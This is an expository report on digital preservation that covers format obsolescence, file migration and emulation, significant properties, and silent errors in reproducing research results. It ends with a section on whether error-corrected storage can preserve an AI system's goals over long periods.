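| The institution's own users can't open it (Jackson, Pearson and Webb) | Obsolete for anyone at Tessella without Project 98 | Readable at the Internet Archive, obsolete on sites without an emulator |

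Flash supports half of Rosenthal's explanation. So many people cared about the old animations that some of them wrote a new player without pay. But wide use did not keep the original player available, although the comparison with network protocols suggests it would have. Many independent programs can read HTML, but nearly everyone who watched Flash relied on one company's plugin, so Adobe and the browser makers could switch it off for everybody once they had agreed on a date.

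### Rare formats and longer periods

In their 2025 essay, Reich and Rosenthal describe the dispute as a civil war that their side won. They write that the first two decades of the Web showed that its formats "essentially don't go obsolete". Flash is an exception to this claim. They also have the impression that advocacy of preparing for conversion has died down, but admit that they no longer follow the field closely. Both took part in the dispute, and their essay adds no new count of formats.

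Jackson's and Holden's collections both came from the public Web, so they can't show how often formats that people seldom put there become unreadable. Engineering drawings, hospital scans and the output of laboratory instruments are often in formats that only one manufacturer's software can read. If the manufacturer closes, there may be no group of enthusiasts to write replacement software.

Rosenthal accepts that such formats can cause trouble, but says they hold a tiny fraction of what needs preserving. He doesn't measure that fraction, which probably varies a lot between institutions. Jackson reports that most items in the British Library are in safe formats such as PDF and TIFF, but that a significant part of the collection is not, partly because the library can't choose the formats of material that publishers must deposit by law. The UK Sound Map, a collection of recordings by the public,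 received files in whatever format each person's phone produced. Jackson also found that the value of an item had little to do with how popular its format was. Nearly all the web pictures and videos from 1997 in Holden's sample still open, but an engineer who needs the drawings for a bridge built that year may not be able to open them.

No one can say much about periods longer than a few decades either. If Flash is counted as the only one of Rosenthal's 100 formats to become unreadable between 1995 and 2020, the half-life would be about 1,700 years. Electronic computers have existed for only about 80 years, so that estimate deserves no more trust than a disk's million-hour rating. Rosenthal was fairly confident that the half-life was longer than 100 years. If it were exactly 100 years, only about one in a thousand of today's common formats would still be readable after a thousand years.

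## Do converting old files and emulating old computers preserve what the files meant?

Even if common formats rarely become unreadable, an archive needs a plan for those that do. Converting a file to a newer format or emulating the old computer can make the file readable again. Archivists have much less evidence about whether readers then see what the author put there.

### Three times to convert a file

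A conversion program reads the old file by the rules of its format and builds a description of the contents in memory, recording, for example, that one line is a heading and one cell holds a formula. It then writes each item in the new format, approximating or leaving out any that have no equivalent. If the programmer misunderstood the old format, the new file may contain mistakes that cause no error message.

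Archives differ mainly in when they convert. Rosenthal, Lipkis and colleagues, in *Transparent Format Migration of Preserved Web Content*, describe three approaches:

- **On arrival.** The National Archives of Australia received government files in many proprietary formats and converted them to a few carefully chosen ones before storing them. This postpones the next conversion and leaves fewer formats to look after, but the conversion may lose something at the start.
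- **In successive generations.** When a format seems likely to lose its software, the archive converts all its files in that format at once. It does the same again when the replacement grows old. An archive in Florida, DAITSS, planned to work this way.
- **On request.** The archive stores only the original and converts it when a reader asks for it, using the best converter available at the time.

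The Australian and Florida archives also kept the originals, which suggests that they didn't entirely trust their converters.

LOCKSS's designers chose to convert files when readers request them. When a browser requests a file, it sends a list of the formats it accepts. The designers wanted each LOCKSS box to compare that list with the stored file's format and, if they didn't match, to find a suitable converter and send the result. In 2004 they tested a simplified version by setting the software to act as though browsers no longer accepted GIF, a common image format. The software converted each GIF image to the newer PNG format and delivered it at the original web address. The designers compared screenshots of a journal page before and after, and reported no visible change and no noticeable delay.

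The trial showed that a reader can receive a converted file without doing anything special. But the conversion was easy, because PNG was designed to replace GIF, converters were widely available, and a PNG can store every pixel of a still GIF exactly. CLOCKSS says that work on a full version is on hold until a format in its collection is at risk of becoming obsolete, and that it might then use emulation instead.

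### How small losses add up

If each conversion keeps 99% of what matters in a file, about 90% remains after ten conversions in a row (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), and about 61% after fifty.

The 99% is an illustration, not a measured rate. Real losses are less even, since one conversion might drop every footnote and the next nine might lose nothing. But a converter has only the latest file to work from, so it can't restore what an earlier conversion dropped. If one conversion rounds the tank pressure from 123.456 to 123.5, every later version will have 123.5 at best.

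An archive that converts from the original each time avoids this accumulation. Its readers get a file that has been converted only once, so in this example they get 99% of what matters, whether they ask in the tenth generation or the fiftieth. The archive can also correct a bad conversion later, as the US National Archives did with its bombing records.

Converting directly from the original file requires somebody to keep a converter for the oldest format working, whereas each converter in a chain has to connect only two formats that people are using at the same time. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest writing converters before a format falls out of use and preserving them too, partly because a converter's code documents the format. But a preserved converter is also an old program and needs a computer that can run it.

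### How emulation works

A program consists of instructions for a particular kind of processor, and another kind can't follow them directly. An emulator translates them as it goes:

1. It sets aside part of the new computer's memory to stand for the old computer's memory and processor.
2. It opens a disk image, an exact copy of an old disk that holds the operating system, the original program and the file.
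3. It reads the next old instruction and carries out the equivalent steps on the new computer.
4. When the old program draws on its screen or waits for a key, the emulator draws in a window or passes on the user's keystroke.
5. It returns to step 3, typically millions of times a second.

The emulator doesn't need information about the file's format, because the original program reads the file. One emulated computer can therefore open many different files. *Towards a Universal Virtual Interactor (UVI) for Digital Objects* (Cochrane, Rechert and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a preserved Windows 98 computer with Microsoft Office 97, which could open many documents with little extra work for each.

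The reader needn't install anything either, because a team at the University of Freiburg built a service that runs emulators on remote servers. When a reader clicks a link to an old CD-ROM, the service assigns a server, which can take up to 90 seconds, and starts the emulator. The reader then sees an old Macintosh start up in the browser and open the disc.

Archivists can also combine the two methods. A script can replay recorded keystrokes and mouse clicks in the emulated program to open a file and save it in a newer format. The original program reads the file, so it should interpret it correctly, but it can save only in formats that existed when the program was written.

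### A computer described on paper

An emulator is also software, so when today's computers go out of use, someone will have to rewrite it for new ones or run it inside another emulator. In 2017, Rosenthal warned that changes in emulation technology would break the emulations that libraries were offering on the Web. He wanted libraries to publish them in a form that others could collect and run with later emulators.

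Rewriting an emulator is difficult once the original machine is gone. In *Trustworthy 100-Year Digital Objects*, Gladney and Lorie (2003) point out that a programmer in 2105 could not compare an emulated computer from 2005 with a working one, and would have to rely on the specification. Gladney and Lorie had never seen a complete and correct specification for a practical computer or program longer than a few hundred lines.

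Raymond Lorie of IBM had proposed a way round this in 2001. He designed an imaginary computer, the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC), that was simple enough for someone to describe completely. It has fewer than 40 instructions, which do things like copy data, do whole-number arithmetic and compare values. An archive would use it as follows:

1. A programmer writes a decoder for a file format in UVC instructions.
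2. The programmer checks the decoder against the original software while both still run.
3. The archive stores the file, the decoder and the description of the UVC.
4. A century later, someone uses the description to write a UVC emulator for the computers of the time.
5. The decoder runs on that emulator and returns the file's contents with labels explaining them.

Gladney and Lorie estimated from a prototype that writing an emulator for the Universal Virtual Computer (UVC) would take one person less than a year, and that each new type of computer would need only one. To preserve a program, an archive would also store an emulator of the program's original computer, written in UVC instructions.

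In 2015, Long Tien Nguyen and the computing pioneer Alan Kay made a similar proposal in *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*. They designed an even simpler machine, Chifir, and described it on a single page so that a future programmer could build it in an afternoon. An archive would store a whole interactive system in a form that Chifir could run, rather than a decoder for each format. Their example was Smalltalk-72, an early programming system from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

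A page of instructions leaves far less for a future reader to get wrong than the manual for a real computer, but the reader still has to understand the language it is written in. Gladney and Lorie accept that nobody can define a language without using another, and they rely on widely taught standards and some repetition to reduce misunderstandings. In OAIS terms, the chain of explanations still ends in the readers' knowledge base. Running the program also shows only what it originally displayed. For the tank file, even a perfect emulator would show 123.456, and the reader would still have to find out the unit.

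IBM and the Dutch national library built a working UVC decoder, but the approach didn't spread. Cochrane and colleagues say its main weakness was that every new format needed new UVC code. Rosenthal (2015) argues in *Emulation & Virtualization as Preservation Strategies* that it diverted effort from more practical work. Only archives had a use for the UVC, so they couldn't benefit from the emulators that hardware companies and game enthusiasts were already writing.

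Later projects relied on software with more users. The Dutch library helped build Dioscuri, an emulator that ran on the Java virtual machine, another imaginary computer but one that businesses used every day. This replaced a description meant never to change with software that many people had reasons to maintain, which is probably the better choice for the next few decades. A one-page description would be more useful if maintenance stopped for a century and someone had to start again.

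### What comparisons with the original have found

The best-known test took place at Archives New Zealand, where Euan Cochrane wrote the report *Rendering Matters* (2012). According to the Open Planets Foundation's *Digital Preservation Research Activities and Open Questions at Archives New Zealand*, staff planned to open each file in what they believed was its original software, then in several other combinations of hardware and software, and compare the results. An excerpt published by Digital Scholarship says the aim was to find out whether changing the hardware or software alters the information users see.

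They often did. The comparison supports the conclusion that opening an office document in different software can change what it shows. Cochrane and colleagues later cited the report's visual examples as a demonstration that archives need to offer files in their original software, or at least in software from the same period, but whether an archive needs the original program also depends on how much those changes matter to its readers.

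Cochrane went on to run emulation work at Yale University Library, so he had a professional interest in the answer. In a later example, he opened a Microsoft Works file on an emulated Windows 98 computer and then in a current version of Word, to show that newer software can distort or lose content (Cochrane, 2018). A single file chosen to make the point can't show how often this happens.

In *Identifying Barriers To File Rendering In Bit-level Preservation Repositories*, Rimkus and Witmer tested a random sample of 5,043 files from the 8.2 million in the University of Illinois library's archive. Between October 2015 and March 2016, they tried to open each file in current software and recorded 564 failures, or 11%. Of these, 434 were JPEG 2000 images, a format the library had adopted for preservation in 2007. These images met the format's standard and opened in some specialist programs, but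 Photoshop rejected them. The failure rate among all the other files was about 3%.

Rimkus and Witmer passed a file if it opened without apparent problems, and did not compare it with how it appeared in its original software. A web page passed if it opened as text, even if its images were missing, and program code passed if it was readable, whether or not it ran. Their 89% pass rate is therefore an estimate of how many files opened, and some of those may have shown the wrong content.

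In *Quattro Pro for DOS revisited* (2025), the digital preservation researcher Johan van der Knijff opened spreadsheets he had made in 1996 with the program Quattro Pro. In 2014 he had thought the format might be obsolete because the only current program that could read it made several mistakes. By 2025 the free program LibreOffice Calc could open all his files. He compared the results with those from the original program running in an emulator.

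A simple table of numbers and text looked almost the same in both, apart from details such as the date format. A file with a chart was also usable. Another spreadsheet, which looked up soil data in a second file, gave different answers:

| Cell | Original program | Calc, on opening | Calc, after relinking and recalculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| B5, a depth | 30 | 30 | "sal" |
| G4, a soil type | "c" | An error code | 3133.03 |

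The formula in B5 hadn't changed, but the two programs interpreted its reference to column 6 of the soil table differently. Quattro Pro counts the first column as 0, so it took the value from the seventh column, while Calc counts the first column as 1 and took the value from the sixth.

Old spreadsheets also store the last result of each formula, which could have protected the reader. Calc loaded the stored numbers but not the stored text. When it opened a small test file that didn't depend on a second spreadsheet, Calc immediately showed correct numbers beside wrong text, with no error message. Van der Knijff's best guess is that Calc had recalculated only the text cells.

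If an archive had used Calc to convert that spreadsheet and then discarded the original, later readers would have found it almost impossible to trace the errors. Van der Knijff recommends keeping the original file and a full record of the conversion, and giving readers both. He found the mistakes because he had made the spreadsheet himself and could still run the old program.

### Deciding what has to survive

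Archives that convert files decide which changes they can accept by listing significant properties, the features that must survive for a digital object to count as preserved. For a letter, these might be the words, their order and the date. For a spreadsheet, they might include the formulas as well as the results.

*On The Significant Properties of Spreadsheets* (2021), also by van der Knijff, describes how one group drew up such a list using a method from the earlier InSPECT project. The group collected as many properties as it could from sample files, analysis software and format specifications, sorted them into categories, and linked these to how people expected to use a spreadsheet. An archive can then compare a converted file with the original, one property at a time.

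The main objection is that no list suits every future user, and the archive has to write its list decades before those users arrive. An economist may want only the figures in a company's accounts, but an auditor will also need the formulas. Someone studying office work in the 1990s might care about the colours and layout, and a fraud investigator might look first at the hidden columns.

An archive can't decide what to preserve from the author's wishes alone. In *Principles For Digital Preservation*, Henry Gladney gives the example of a televised concert. The sound reflects off the walls, enters imperfect microphones and passes through several circuits before viewers hear it. People choose subjectively which of those signals to call the original, though an archive can record how each version came about. Gladney and Lorie wanted authors to separate essential information from irrelevant technical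 detail, but they also advised keeping the original data whenever an archive simplified it, since nobody can predict every future use.

Emulation, which Rothenberg advocated, seems to avoid the problem because the original software reproduces everything it used to show. One critic, quoted by Gladney and Lorie, replied that Rothenberg was preserving the functions of computer systems when archives needed records that could serve as evidence. He also said Rothenberg should specify which characteristics of a record mattered and show that conversion damaged them.

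The critic was right that nobody can judge whether a loss is serious without deciding what the record is for. But that decision is hard, which is a good reason to want a method that requires fewer such decisions. Emulation still requires some. Yale's staff choose a processor, sound card, screen resolution and language settings for each emulated computer, and these choices can change how the software looks and behaves.

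Some users don't want the original experience. *In-browser emulation* (Rosenthal, 2013) gives the example of the Library of Congress's collection of Twitter posts, which scholars wanted to analyse as one large dataset. An emulated browser that displayed one post at a time would have been little help to them. A reader of the article added that people in the future may find today's software as awkward as most people now find WordStar, a word processor from around 1980.

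If an archive keeps the original bits, a poor list of significant properties does less harm. The archive can use the list to check the copy it makes for today's readers, and make a different copy for someone who needs formulas or hidden columns. If it discards the original after conversion, it can't recover anything it left off the list.

### Video games

Video game players care mostly about how the program behaves, so converting the files separately is rarely enough. Winget and Murray (2008), in *Collecting and Preserving Videogames and Their Related Materials*, report that the designer Jaron Lanier refused to claim an emulated version of *Moon Dust*, one of his early games, as his work. After seeing it, he said the pacing was so different that it wasn't the game he had designed.

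Winget and Murray explain that a modern computer may run an old game too fast, and say there is no way to fully document the original speed. That seems too pessimistic, because engineers know the clock speeds of old processors and can time surviving machines, and many emulators slow themselves down to match. The *Moon Dust* case is one designer's judgement of one emulation, but it shows that a game can run without crashing and still lack something its designer considered essential.

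It is unclear whose opinion should count. Designers may not fully understand their own intentions, and large teams now make most games. Art conservators have argued for decades about how far to follow an artist's wishes. The rescuers of the BBC Domesday discs similarly disagreed about whether to keep the slight faults in the pictures.

Online games are even harder to preserve. *World of Warcraft* depends on its publisher's servers and on thousands of people playing at once. An archive could save the program, and perhaps the server software, but a historian who ran them would find no other players. Winget and Murray think emulation can preserve only a fragment of such a game, so archives also need descriptions of how it worked and what its makers intended. They also mention reinterpretation, a fourth method used for digital art, in which someone recreates the work with new technology, much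 as a theater company stages an old play.

Even a single-player game may be difficult to emulate if it needs a modern graphics processor. In 2015 Rosenthal examined QEMU, a widely used open-source emulator. Its generic graphics card worked with almost any operating system but did all the drawing in software, which made games that needed a graphics processor unusable.

### Why archives planned for migration

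Rothenberg recommended emulation in 1995, but almost every large digital archive that opened over the next two decades planned for migration. According to Rosenthal's 2013 article, archivists chose migration because they thought they would have to write the emulators themselves, which would take rare skills and a lot of work, and would need many of them to cover so many kinds of computer. They also expected readers to find emulators too difficult to set up.

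Those beliefs were reasonable in 1995. Even Rothenberg (1999), in *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, said that emulation needed further research and proof that it was feasible. Migration looked more practical because offices already converted documents whenever they changed software.

Rosenthal, who had chosen migration for LOCKSS in 2004, reconsidered emulation because conditions had changed. Businesses now routinely ran virtual machines, and enthusiasts had written emulators for thousands of old games. Two processor families, x86 and ARM, had come to dominate computing, so the number of emulators that archives needed had almost stopped growing. Browsers could also display an emulated computer as part of a web page. He still thought format obsolescence was rare, but he now agreed with Rothenberg that emulation was the best response when it occurred. By 2012 Rothenberg had also shifted his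 position and recommended preparing for both migration and emulation.

In his 2015 report, Rosenthal was more cautious about the cost. Archives already lacked the money to collect most of what they wanted, and preparing an item for emulation cost more than preparing it for migration. He warned that spending more on emulation might leave even less for collecting. He thought the two main barriers to emulation were poor tools for preparing disk images and restrictive copyright law.

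Archives have since made some progress on emulation tools. By 2019 the German National Library was using emulators to open old CD-ROMs for readers automatically, and Cochrane and colleagues at Yale were building a shared network in which one library could set up an emulated computer for others to reuse. The Yale group aimed to have 3,000 combinations of operating system and software ready by July 2020, and was still presenting the programme at a conference in 2022, in *Useable Software Forever*.

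Copyright remains a barrier, especially for games. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to let libraries and archives give researchers remote access to preserved games that are no longer on sale. Van der Knijff tested his spreadsheets in 2025 by downloading a copy of Quattro Pro and a free emulator. The installer didn't recognise its second disk, so he copied the files from both disks into one folder and ran it from there.

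## Can a file open without error and still give the wrong meaning?

Van der Knijff's soil spreadsheet opened in a current program and showed wrong values without a warning. He noticed only because he had written it. Most people who open an old file can't check it from memory, so researchers can't use error logs and complaints to measure how often this happens. Instead, they have run the same material twice and compared the results, or searched published files for mistakes that leave a recognisable trace.

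A preserved file can give a wrong result because software now behaves differently, a program or library it relies on is missing, or a word or code in it has changed meaning. A missing library usually causes an error message, but changes in behaviour or meaning often don't.

### The same brain scans in different software

FreeSurfer is a program that measures the brain from MRI scans. It assigns each small cube of the image to a brain structure, then calculates each structure's volume and the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) ran the same 30 scans through three versions of FreeSurfer, using Macintosh and Hewlett-Packard computers and two versions of the Macintosh operating system.

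Repeated runs on the same computer with the same software gave identical results, so the differences came from the changes in the set-up, not from chance. The table gives the average size of the differences, ignoring direction.

| What changed | Difference in volume | Difference in cortical thickness |
|---|---|---|
| FreeSurfer 4.3.1 or 4.5.0 to 5.0.0 | 8.6–8.9% | 2.7–2.8% |
| FreeSurfer 4.3.1 to 4.5.0 | 3.1–3.3% | 1.1% |
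| Macintosh to Hewlett-Packard | 3.4–4.3% | about 1.5% |
| Mac OS X 10.5 to 10.6 | 3.3–4.1% | 1.4–1.6% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, about half of the 178 volumes differed significantly between version 5.0.0 and the earlier versions. Changing only the computer or the operating system did not significantly change any volume, but it did affect a few thickness measurements.

Some of the differences were similar in size to the effects of disease. The parahippocampal gyrus, a region near the hippocampus, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. An earlier study found it 14% smaller on the left and 28% smaller on the right in patients than in healthy people. Changing the version of FreeSurfer altered the measured volume by 13% and 11%, respectively. A researcher who upgraded halfway through a study could therefore mistake a change caused by the software for an effect of disease.

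These results don't show that version 5.0.0 was worse, because Gronenschild and colleagues did not compare any version with measurements made by hand. They point out that a difference between versions doesn't by itself imply a difference in accuracy. The differences went in both directions, so the average change in volume across all structures was under 3%. Some small upgrades, such as from Mac OS X 10.6.4 to 10.6.5, changed nothing.

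Many programs use routines from shared files, called system libraries, for tasks such as arithmetic. *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems* concludes that differences in these libraries most likely explain why the same version of FreeSurfer gave different results on different systems. An archive could therefore keep both the scans and FreeSurfer unchanged, confirm this with checksums, and still get different volume measurements after upgrading the operating system.

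### Gene names that became dates

Spreadsheet programs guess the type of each value a user enters. Excel converts the gene name SEPT2 to the date "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar". It reads the laboratory identifier 2310009E13 as a number in scientific notation and shows 2.31E+19. It gives no warning, and once the user saves the file, the cell no longer contains the original entry.

Biologists described the problem in 2004. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta searched 35,175 Excel files published with articles in 18 journals (*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, 2016). They found gene lists in the files of 3,597 articles and confirmed gene name errors in 704 of those articles (19.6%). Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 articles (30.9%) in a follow-up covering 2014 to 2020 (*Gene name errors*, 2021).

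The second study covered many more journals and also looked for five-digit numbers, which is how a spreadsheet stores dates internally, so its higher figure doesn't mean that the problem had grown. The rate stayed between 28% and 33% from year to year, and it hadn't fallen despite the publicity that followed the 2016 article.

One file contained dates such as Feb-97, Aug-97 and Nov-97, and its other columns showed that these had once been the names of MARCH, SEPT and DEC genes. Excel can number days from a start date in either 1900 or 1904, and someone probably copied the dates from a workbook that used 1904 into one that used 1900. The day numbers stay the same when this happens, but each date moves back by four years and a day, so 1 March 2001 becomes 28 February 1997.

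The programs have also changed. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues found that Google Sheets left gene names unchanged, while LibreOffice Calc turned them into dates. By 2021, the two programs' behavior had reversed, so someone who had switched to Google Sheets because of the 2016 test could have been introducing the errors.

The researchers usually caused this damage before they published the file, so an archive faithfully preserves "2-Sep". Readers can often work out the original name from another column, such as the gene's position in the genome, but 166 of the 987 damaged files in the 2016 study had no such column. *Gene Updater*, a web tool for repairing these lists, automatically corrected 78.6% of the damaged files in a small test on articles from June 2022. It failed on files where "Mar-01" could stand for either MARC1 or MARCH1 and nothing else identified the gene.

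Some scientists have argued that the errors rarely affect an article's conclusions. That may be true, since a list can contain thousands of genes and only a few have names that look like dates. The people most at risk are those who later search the list for one of the missing genes.

### Re-running archived research code

Research code depends on a lot of other software, so it's a good place to look for missing dependencies. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested 9,078 files written in R, a programming language for statistics. Researchers had deposited the files in the Harvard Dataverse repository between 2010 and 2020 to accompany their articles. The team tried each file in three versions of R and counted it as a success if it worked in any of them.

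Of the files that did not time out, 74% stopped with an error. The team then used a program to fix common problems, such as missing libraries and references to folders that existed only on the author's computer. According to the article's summary, 56% still failed, but the counts in its main text (1,472 successes and 2,223 errors) give 60%.

Most of these failures were obvious because the program stopped. R can also cause errors that are harder to notice, because by default it installs the latest version of a library, which may behave differently from the version the author used. To check whether successful runs gave the right results, Trisovic and colleagues picked three packages at random from the 127 in which every file had run. One included records of the author's own results. When the code was rerun, two of the three new records contained the same tables as the originals. The third differed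 in some decimal places, perhaps because R could not find one of the libraries.

Jupyter notebooks allow a much larger comparison because they store code together with the results it produced for the author. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, re-ran 10,388 notebooks after installing all the software that each one listed. Only 1,203 finished without an error. Of these, 879 gave the same results as the stored ones and 324, or about 27%, gave different ones. Obvious failures were far more common, with about 28 notebooks stopping with an error for every one that finished with a different result.

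Many obvious failures can be repaired. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) retried 443 notebooks from the same collection in containers, which are isolated software packages that don't depend on what else is on the computer. They fixed the installation of dependencies in 64 of the 96 collections of code where it had failed before. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), limited repairs raised the number of usable research programs from 13 to 24 out of 39.

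In the container study, 59 notebooks finished without an error, but only 15 matched the original in every cell. Some mismatches were harmless. At least 114 of the 443 notebooks used random numbers, the current time or something similar, so their results could have changed even if the author had rerun them a minute later.

The newest large study covers published findings rather than individual files. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Miske, Abatayo and colleagues randomly sampled 600 articles published between 2009 and 2018 and could obtain data for fewer than a third. In the published version, they tested 143 articles and could reproduce 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning that every figure was within 15% of the original, with a separate limit for p-values. According to the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly,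 they could reproduce 88% at least approximately when they had both the author's data and code, but 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources and write new code.

These rates don't measure decay over time. A mismatch may come from a typo in the original article, and among the articles the team could test, older ones did no worse than newer ones. Even new code can fail to reproduce its published results. *ReproBridge* (2026) examined 36 recent machine-learning papers and found that 70.3% of 1,463 reported results were numerically compatible with a new run.

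Journals can help by asking authors for data and code when they submit an article. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* covered 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share both, and found that more than 85% of the published claims were reproducible.

### Words and codes that change their meaning

A reader can look up a code in the wrong list even when the software has processed it correctly. Health services record causes of illness and death with the International Classification of Diseases. In its ninth revision, E850 stands for accidental poisoning by painkillers and related drugs. In the tenth, E85.0 stands for an inherited form of amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs. Data files often leave out the decimal point, so E850 can mean either.

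A new revision can also change how many deaths officials attribute to each cause. The United States began using the tenth revision for deaths in 1999. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics classified the same large set of 1996 death certificates under both revisions. The tenth gave about 30% fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia, and about 55% more from Alzheimer's disease. Someone who combined death counts from before and after the change without knowing this would see a sudden fall in pneumonia deaths, mostly caused by the new rules.

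The committee that names human genes renamed SEPT1 as SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 as MARCHF1 to stop spreadsheets from turning the names into dates. Readers of older tables can easily match the names using a list of old and new ones, because each name refers to exactly one gene. Matching is harder when a revision divides old categories or changes the rules for choosing between them.

Library catalogues show similar changes over a longer period. *A Computational Approach to Historical Ontologies* (2020) applied the Library of Congress subject headings from 1910 to a digital collection of nineteenth-century knowledge. Of the headings it produced, 6.2% no longer appeared in FAST, a simplified modern vocabulary based on the Library's headings. That figure excludes headings that kept their spelling but now cover different subjects. These are more likely to mislead a reader because a search for them still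 works.

PERICLES, a research project funded by the European Union, tried to help archives deal with such changes. It aimed to keep digital content accessible while everything around it changed, according to the *Status Report of the DPHEP Collaboration* (2015), from a group that preserves particle-physics data. One paper it funded, *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field* (2015), represents words as positions in a mathematical space and tracks how they move relative to one another.

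*A Physical Metaphor to Study Semantic Drift* (2016) applied a similar approach to the catalogue of Tate, which holds Britain's national art collection. The researchers used the subject terms attached to 46,381 artworks from two periods, 1796–1844 and 1960–2009, and divided each period into five-year steps. For each step they made a map that grouped related terms. They measured drift by counting how often groups split or merged from one map to the next.

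An archive could use a method like this to find terms that need attention, but not to determine whether a word has changed its meaning. Two terms may move apart on the map only because artists stopped painting the two subjects together. Even when the meaning has changed, the map doesn't show what an earlier cataloguer meant by the word, so a reader needs a definition from the time.

### Keeping a known answer to check against

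Fixity checks would pass in all these cases, since the system library, the new revision of the disease codes and the reader's understanding are outside the preserved file. An archive can find such changes by storing what programmers call a reference output, a result produced while the original software and its users were still available, and comparing it with the result of running the same task later.

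DESY, a particle-physics laboratory in Hamburg, built a system to do this for experiments at its HERA collider, which shut down in 2007. DESY kept moving the experiments' software to newer systems and tested it after each change. Another option, Ozerov and South (2013) explain in *A Validation Framework for the Long Term Preservation of High Energy Physics*, was to freeze a working computer system as a virtual machine. They expected this to work for a while, but thought a frozen system would become harder to change and less secure with age.

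The H1 experiment alone planned up to 500 tests. These compile about 100 software packages, then simulate particle collisions, process the results and carry out a full physics analysis. *The H1 Data Preservation Project* (2012) reports that some tests compare the graphs produced by the analyses. If a test fails, staff compare its output with that of the last successful run and look for the cause. By 2013 the HERA experiments had made more than 300 runs, which helped find and fix several long-standing bugs.

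Suppose that in 2009 a company deposits a log of three tank pressures (123, 124 and 124 kilopascals) and a short program written in version 2 of the programming language Python. The program divides the sum of the readings by three and prints "over limit" if the result is above 123.5.

1. In 2009 the archive runs the program and stores the output: an average of 123, within the limit. It also records the version of Python and decides that later results may differ by at most 0.01.
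2. In 2026 the archive runs the same program in Python 3. It finishes without an error and gives an average of 123.67, over the limit.
3. The archive's software compares the two averages, finds a difference of 0.67 and reports a failed test. The checksums of the log and the program still match.
4. Staff run the program in Python 2 on an emulated computer and get 123 again, so the new version of Python must be the cause.
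5. They look up the difference. When Python 2 divided one whole number by another, it dropped the remainder. Python 3 keeps it.

The average of the three readings is 123.67, so the old output was wrong and the change in software corrected it. The archive should still keep the old output. An inspector may have passed the tank in 2009 because the program said it was within the limit, and anyone investigating that decision needs to know what the inspector saw. The archive can keep both results with a note explaining the difference.

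The permitted difference can be too large or too small. The 15% that Miske and colleagues allowed would have let through the average change in brain volume between FreeSurfer versions. Requiring an exact match would fail any notebook that prints the current date. Small changes can also add up, as they do in repeated conversions, and staff may miss this if they compare each run only with the one before. DESY keeps the output of every run, so its staff can compare any two versions.

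You can't tell whether old code still gives the right result unless someone stored the expected output. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested 100 packages of research material, of which 40 ran completely. Of those 40, 35% matched the original results, 30% gave different ones and 5% gave none. The researchers couldn't check the remaining 30% because the packages didn't make clear what the output should look like. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) found that a ready-made software environment removed nearly all the problems with running code but could not make up for missing reference outputs.

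Re-running a program also can't test how people understand its output. If a reader mistakes the tank pressures for absolute pressures, the program will still print the expected average. Testing understanding requires a person to answer a question whose correct answer is already recorded, as with the preservation objectives in OAIS. For codes, an archive can classify the same sample under the old and new systems, as the National Center for Health Statistics did. The centre needed the death certificates as well as the old codes, because a code alone doesn't contain enough information to apply the new rules.

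## Does an exact copy of an AI system's goal preserve the goal?

An AI system may store its goal as a written rule, as a utility function (a formula that scores each possible outcome) or in the weights of a neural network. This goal encoding is a string of bits, so the methods that protect journals can protect it too. Whether they also protect the goal depends on the interpreter, which is the program, person or AI system that turns the encoding into meaning or action.

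### The argument from error correction

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a detailed version of the argument that stored goals could last for millions of years. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The report covers what would then be feasible, not what is likely.

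The argument begins with how much detail a computer can store. Writing let people pass on more of their views than speech did, but the people who wrote the Bible recorded too little for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas raised by new technology. A digital record could hold far more, perhaps even a whole mind that people could question about new cases.

Error correction deals with small faults in the stored bits. A computer can protect its calculations in a similar way, by doing each part several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common answer. If the original calculation takes *w* operations, the protected one takes roughly *w* × log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is enormous. To survive larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre, the institution keeps copies in many places and replaces any it loses. Only a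 worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy them all.

Keeping extra copies of data can make errors very unlikely. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. An unprotected bit would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. If the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them daily to the majority value, the chance of even one wrong bit in a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over the same period is about one in 10,000.

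That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that someone will supply electricity and new hardware for a billion years. The field studies found that disk faults cluster, so the true risk would be higher. Forethought's report acknowledges that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults. Still, an institution rich enough to last that long could afford more than five copies, and this is probably the strongest part of the argument.

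Formation Research, an organisation that studies how harmful features of society might become permanent, agrees that digital systems can preserve values "impeccably" for the long term. It discusses only systems of roughly human ability, and concludes that such a system could keep its control over some domain in exactly the same state forever. As evidence, it points out that operating systems behave consistently when people replace the hardware. That is true enough for everyday use, but the brain-scan comparisons showed that a new computer or operating system can change a program's results.

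### What error correction leaves out

Forethought draws a more limited conclusion than Formation Research. Error correction guarantees that programs are stored and executed correctly, but Forethought adds that it "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning may cause value drift, an unintended change over time in what the system pursues.

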